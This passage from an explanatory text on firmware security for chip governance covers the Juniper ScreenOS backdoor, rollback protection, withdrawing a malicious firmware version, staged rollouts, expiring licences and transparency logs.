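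The output looked as random as before to anyone without d, so testing its randomness could not have revealed the change. ScreenOS had a self-test that compared the generator's output with a stored answer, but the intruder changed the stored answer too. Juniper had also intended to pass the output through a second generator, which would have blocked the attack, but a programming error by its own engineers in 2008 kept the second generator from ever running. The accredited laboratory that certified ScreenOS missed this.

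If examiners had compared each release with the previous one, as the examiners of version 8 do, they would have seen a new constant. They could have asked which approved change accounted for it without understanding the cryptography. That question might have exposed the intruder, depending on how the change got into the source, but Juniper refused to give details. Checkoway and colleagues could not establish who made either change, so the case may involve an insider or an outsider.

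Juniper replaced its signing key while the malicious code was in circulation. The old key might have been exposed, according to a copy of its alert in *New updated ScreenOS Signing Key, Boot Loader and ScreenOS images* (2014). According to Juniper's download page for one model, the SSG140, the switch took place on 18 August 2014 and every download needs the new key. Those downloads included releases with the intruder's constant, so Juniper had signed the malicious code a second time.

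Juniper's published repair also let outsiders compare the new code with the old releases. Several teams found the password within days, and the security firm Rapid7 published it on 20 December, three days after the announcement. Customers then had to update before attackers tried the password on them. Juniper Networks (2015) told customers that the decryption flaw had no workaround and that they had no way to detect its use.

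Juniper's first repair restored its original Q. That removed the intruder's access, but Juniper has never shown that nobody knew the secret value d for its own Q. It committed to removing Dual EC only after the press covered the researchers' findings.

In October 2025, almost ten years after the repair, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed the password flaw as one that attackers have exploited, according to the public vulnerability database GCVE (2025). The entry doesn't show when the attacks took place, but CISA still set a deadline for dealing with the flaw.

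### Three ways to make a chip refuse an image

*Design for Recovery*, a chapter by Joyner, McCune and colleagues on restoring systems after failures and attacks, describes deny lists, minimum versions and new signing keys as ways to control which old software a machine will accept.

| Method | What the chip refuses afterwards | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Deny list | The listed images | The start-up code needs a protected copy of the list |
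| Minimum version | Every version below the minimum | Nobody can lower the minimum again |
| Key revocation | Everything signed with the old key | The company has to sign all its good images again |

Deny lists suit ordinary applications because the operating system can enforce them. But firmware often installs its own updates, and Joyner and colleagues warn that a maliciously modified component may block its own replacement. For example, it could report a successful update without installing the new version.

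Revoking a key is drastic, and a chip can do it only a few times. CHIPS Alliance, the industry group that maintains the Caliptra security component, lists 128 bits of permanent memory for the firmware's minimum version but only four for revoking one common type of manufacturer's key. The company should save those four bits for stolen keys, and should usually respond to an insider's malicious release by raising the minimum version instead.

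### Withdrawing version 8

1. Identify the image by its hash and stop distributing it. Then search every other release for the same code, because a flaw in the source passes into each later version. At Juniper it had reached two separate release series.
2. Limit who knows, and copy the logs and build machines before anyone cleans them. The insider may still have access, and Joyner and colleagues caution that hasty repairs can tip off an attacker.
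3. Build version 9 with as few changes as possible and put it through all the usual checks. People who had no part in version 8 should do the work. Juniper issued eight repaired builds for older releases on the day of its announcement, so customers did not have to move to a new release to get the fix.
4. Install version 9 on a small group of chips, then offer it to everyone.
5. Raise the minimum version to 9 on each chip that runs version 9 successfully. On a chip that still holds version 8, this would prevent the next start. NVIDIA's *Rollback Protection*, which covers its Jetson modules (small computers for robots and similar devices), gives an example in which a component below the minimum stops the boot.
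6. Ask each chip for a signed report of both its running version and its minimum. A chip that runs version 9 with a minimum of 7 can go back to version 8 tomorrow. The hardware should measure the firmware before it starts and keep the signing key out of its reach, or version 8 could forge the report.
7. Remove version 8 from the download site and keep a copy for investigators. In 2019 or later, the SSG140 page still offered ten unrepaired ScreenOS builds from the affected range, alongside the repaired ones.

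Investigators can meanwhile use the hash to trace who wrote and approved the code. The signing log identifies the approvers, the build provenance identifies the source revision, and the source history identifies the author and reviewers. For Dana's change, these records lead to her tidy-up and the two people who accepted it. Login records may show whether she submitted it herself or someone used her account, but not whether she did it deliberately. Investigators should therefore also examine her other changes, as Collin did with Jia Tan's.

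This works only if the records survive. One of SLSA's aims is to keep all code and change history available for investigations. A company can easily lose some of that history when it moves to a new repository or deletes a former employee's account. It should keep the records for governance firmware for as long as any chip can load the release. Checkoway and colleagues had only the firmware, so they could work out when the code had changed but not who had changed it.

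### When to raise the minimum version

Raising the minimum version immediately blocks the malicious firmware soonest, but it also stops owners from going back if the new version is faulty. Suppose version 9 makes some chips crash under heavy load. Owners can return to version 7 the same evening if the minimum is still 7, but they must wait for version 10 if it is already 9. PSA Certified's *Implementing the 10 Security Goals* quotes guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, that recommends letting authorised people restore an earlier version.

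A chip can raise the minimum firmware version it accepts automatically when it restarts with a newer image, or wait for a separate command. *Firmware Rollback Protections*, guidance from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, describes both methods. CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification* allows a release to carry version 10 and a minimum of 7, so the company can commit to a new minimum later. For Caliptra's own core firmware, however, the specification says the minimum rises as soon as the chip accepts a higher version.

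A company can avoid much of the dilemma by re-releasing version 7's code as version 9. Customers have already run that code for months, so the company can raise the minimum version within days. Customers lose the improvements in version 8 until version 10 arrives. This is a bad choice if version 8 also fixed a vulnerability that attackers know about, or if nobody has checked version 7 for malicious code.

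For governance firmware, the owner should not decide when the minimum version rises. oneAPI's *Firmware Security Version*, part of a set of programming standards for accelerators, describes an interface in which the user sets the minimum. An owner who benefits from the flaw would never raise it. The instruction to raise the minimum should be part of the signed image, and the chip's permanent start-up code should carry it out before any replaceable firmware runs. CHIPS Alliance specifies this arrangement for its design.

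The power to raise the minimum also needs protection. MITRE notes that an attacker who can change the stored number could raise it to prevent future upgrades. Permanent memory is also finite. If it has 32 bits and each increase burns at least one, the minimum can never exceed 32. An insider who got a release signed with a minimum of 32 could use up every bit, and the company could then no longer withdraw firmware by this method. The signing system should therefore refuse any release that raises the minimum by more than one, unless the second organisation agrees to a larger increase.

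### A fleet of 100,000 chips

In a staged release, the company gives a new version to a small share of chips first and to the rest later. Suppose 100,000 chips run version 7, with a minimum version of 7. Version 8 goes to 1,000 of them on day 0, and the total rises to 10,000 on day 14, 50,000 on day 28 and 100,000 on day 42. For simplicity, every chip installs it on the day it becomes available.

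| Time until someone finds the flaw | Chips running version 8 |
|---|---|
| 1 week | 1,000 |
| 3 weeks | 10,000 |
| 33 days, as with xz | 50,000 |
| About 39 months, as with ScreenOS | 100,000 |

Without stages, the figure would be 100,000 in every row. Stages help only when detection is faster than the rollout schedule, which requires someone in the first group to be looking for problems. Customers may not report a licence that lasts too long, so the regulator should run some of the first 1,000 chips itself and let their licences expire. A licence in Petrie's example lasts almost eight days, so a one-week first stage would end before anyone could see what happens at renewal.

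Now suppose a tester finds the flaw on day 21:

| Day | Event | Chips running version 8 | Chips that could load it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | The company stops the release | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 28 | The first 1,000 chips install version 9 | 9,000 | 100,000 |
| 35 | The company raises their minimum to 9 and offers version 9 to everyone | 9,000 | 99,000 |
| 65 | 90% of the remaining chips have version 9 and the new minimum | 900 | 9,900 |

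The last column matters most for governance firmware, because a chip's owner may very much want to install version 8. With an ordinary bug, owners have no wish to install the faulty version, so chips that never received it are safe. After Nvidia withdrew the driver that removed its mining limit, customers copied and shared it, and they could do the same with version 8. Every chip that still accepts the file would then be at risk, even if the company sent it to only 1,000 chips.

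The company can close this gap by writing the IDs of the first 1,000 chips into the early image and having the start-up code reject that image on any other chip. The general release would then need a separate signature, and the examiners would have to confirm that only the list of IDs had changed.

The 90% in the last row is also optimistic, because it is the same for owners with a working restriction and owners without one. If half of the 9,000 chips that run version 8 belong to people who have noticed the flaw and refuse to update, 4,500 will still run version 8 on day 65. Adding the 9,000 chips still on version 7 brings the number that could load version 8 to 13,500.

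A repair should move faster than an ordinary release. Joyner and colleagues recommend building an update system that can run as fast as anyone might need, then slowing it down by policy. In an emergency, staff then only have to change the policy, and they are working with a system they use every week. Joyner and colleagues acknowledge that a faster release leaves less time to test.

### Owners who refuse and chips nobody can reach

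Petrie suggests several ways to get owners to install governance firmware, which would also apply to a repair. A government could require the update by law or make it a condition of easier approval for future chip purchases. The manufacturer could make it a condition of the warranty. Owners would prove compliance with signed reports from their chips.

These incentives work on a cloud company that expects to buy more chips, but not on a holder of smuggled chips, who has no warranty or export approval to lose. The regulator cannot write to that holder either, because it does not know who they are. The owner of an isolated data centre may be willing to update but not hear of the withdrawal for months. The regulator can write to this owner and ask for the reports by email.

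Under the CHIPS Alliance specification, a change of owner does not reset the minimum version, so a chip that refuses version 8 will also refuse it for every later owner. A buyer who wants version 8 has to find a chip that never received the repair. Such chips may sell for more, which would give their owners another reason not to update.

### Licences that expire

An offline licence forces an owner to come back to the regulator, who can then demand proof of version 9 before issuing another. This enforces a withdrawal only if the withdrawn firmware still enforces licences. It works well if version 8 has a flaw elsewhere, for instance in how it reports the chip's location, but it does not work against Dana's change, which lets a chip with version 8 renew itself indefinitely with a used licence.

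Something outside the suspect firmware therefore has to do the checking. The separate guarantee processor that Petrie and colleagues propose could block the chip when an update is overdue, provided the processor's own code is sound. On existing chips, the regulator can at least inspect known owners who stop requesting licences, although a careful owner would keep requesting them.

The drawback of expiry is that honest owners depend on the renewal service. Suppose 100,000 chips have licences with evenly spread expiry dates, and the regulator's service fails for three days.

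| Licence length | Next licence arrives | Chips halted by the failure | Longest a refused chip can run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | On the last day | 10,000 | 30 days |
| 90 days | On the last day | About 3,300 | 90 days |
| 30 days | 7 days early | None | 37 days |

Delivering licences a week early is the best of these, because it adds only a week to the time a chip can run after being refused a new licence. A larger reserve would protect against longer failures, but Petrie warns that owners could stockpile licences in case the regulator stops issuing them. He suggests that regulators ask for evidence that a chip has used its old licences before granting more.

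Joyner and colleagues generally advise against tying software to calendar dates, because an expired certificate can block the repair a system needs. They prefer version numbers or elapsed time. Petrie's licences count clock cycles, so a wrong date cannot stop a chip. But an unused licence does not run down while the chip is switched off, so the chip's owner could use it years later.

Licences also let the regulator restrict owners for reasons other than bad firmware. Petrie mentions that regulators could delay licences broadly if someone discovered very dangerous capabilities in an AI system. A government could use the same power in a trade dispute, and a foreign customer has to plan for that. Publishing the permitted grounds for refusal and requiring several regulators to agree would limit the power without removing it. When firmware is withdrawn, owners should also get a fixed period to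 install version 9 before any refusal takes effect, since an honest owner may need to test the update first.

### What a transparency log exposes

The withdrawal steps so far work only for images the company knows about. A dishonest manager might have had a special version 8 with no licence meter signed for one customer and kept it out of the release records. A transparency log, a public append-only list of released files, makes such an image much harder to hide.

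In a simple design, each entry contains the hash of an image, and the log's summary after n releases depends on everything before it:

- Lₙ = H(Lₙ₋₁, H(imageₙ))

Deleting or altering an old entry changes every later summary, so anyone who saved one can detect the tampering. The operator could still show different lists to different people. Independent observers prevent this by comparing summaries with each other.

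A log is useful only if somebody refuses files missing from it. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a system with this refusal built in, whose servers handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Willison (2024), a software developer, quotes Apple's promise that users' devices will send data only to servers that can prove they run publicly listed software. A server running a secret version made for one target would therefore receive no data.

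Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let outsiders check the log's consistency, download the files behind each entry and run a release in a virtual machine on a Mac. Under its 2024 announcement, Apple has up to 90 days after an entry appears in the log to publish those files, so a bad release could run for weeks before outsiders saw its contents.

In 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centres and Nvidia GPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* includes firmware among the components that its transparency guarantees cover, and adds an append-only record of the hardware in use. Some components must also use at least two security chips or similar mechanisms, from independent suppliers, to prove what they are running, so that one dishonest supplier cannot vouch for them alone. Apple was still introducing these protections over a summer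 trial when it announced them.

For governance firmware, the chip's permanent start-up code should require proof that the image is in the log. Apple can rely on users' phones for this check because users want them to refuse an unlisted server, but the owner of a restricted chip may want to run an unlisted image. The proof can be supplied with the image, so a chip without a network connection can check it. If a chip cannot do this, the regulator can compare the hashes in its signed reports with the log, but only if the owner sends reports.

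If the manager then wants his special version 8 to run, he has to list it in the log. Anyone who reads the log will see two different hashes for version 8 and can ask why. This works even if the log contains only hashes, so it may suit a chip maker that won't publish its code.

The log does not help detect malicious code in a release that everybody gets, so someone still has to examine the file. Customers could download the affected ScreenOS releases from Juniper's own site, and a log would have listed each one accurately for three years. Version 8 with Dana's change would also have a single, correct entry. Once malicious code is discovered, a complete archive helps investigators find the first release that contains it. Checkoway and colleagues had to piece that history together from old firmware, release notes and file dates that did not agree.
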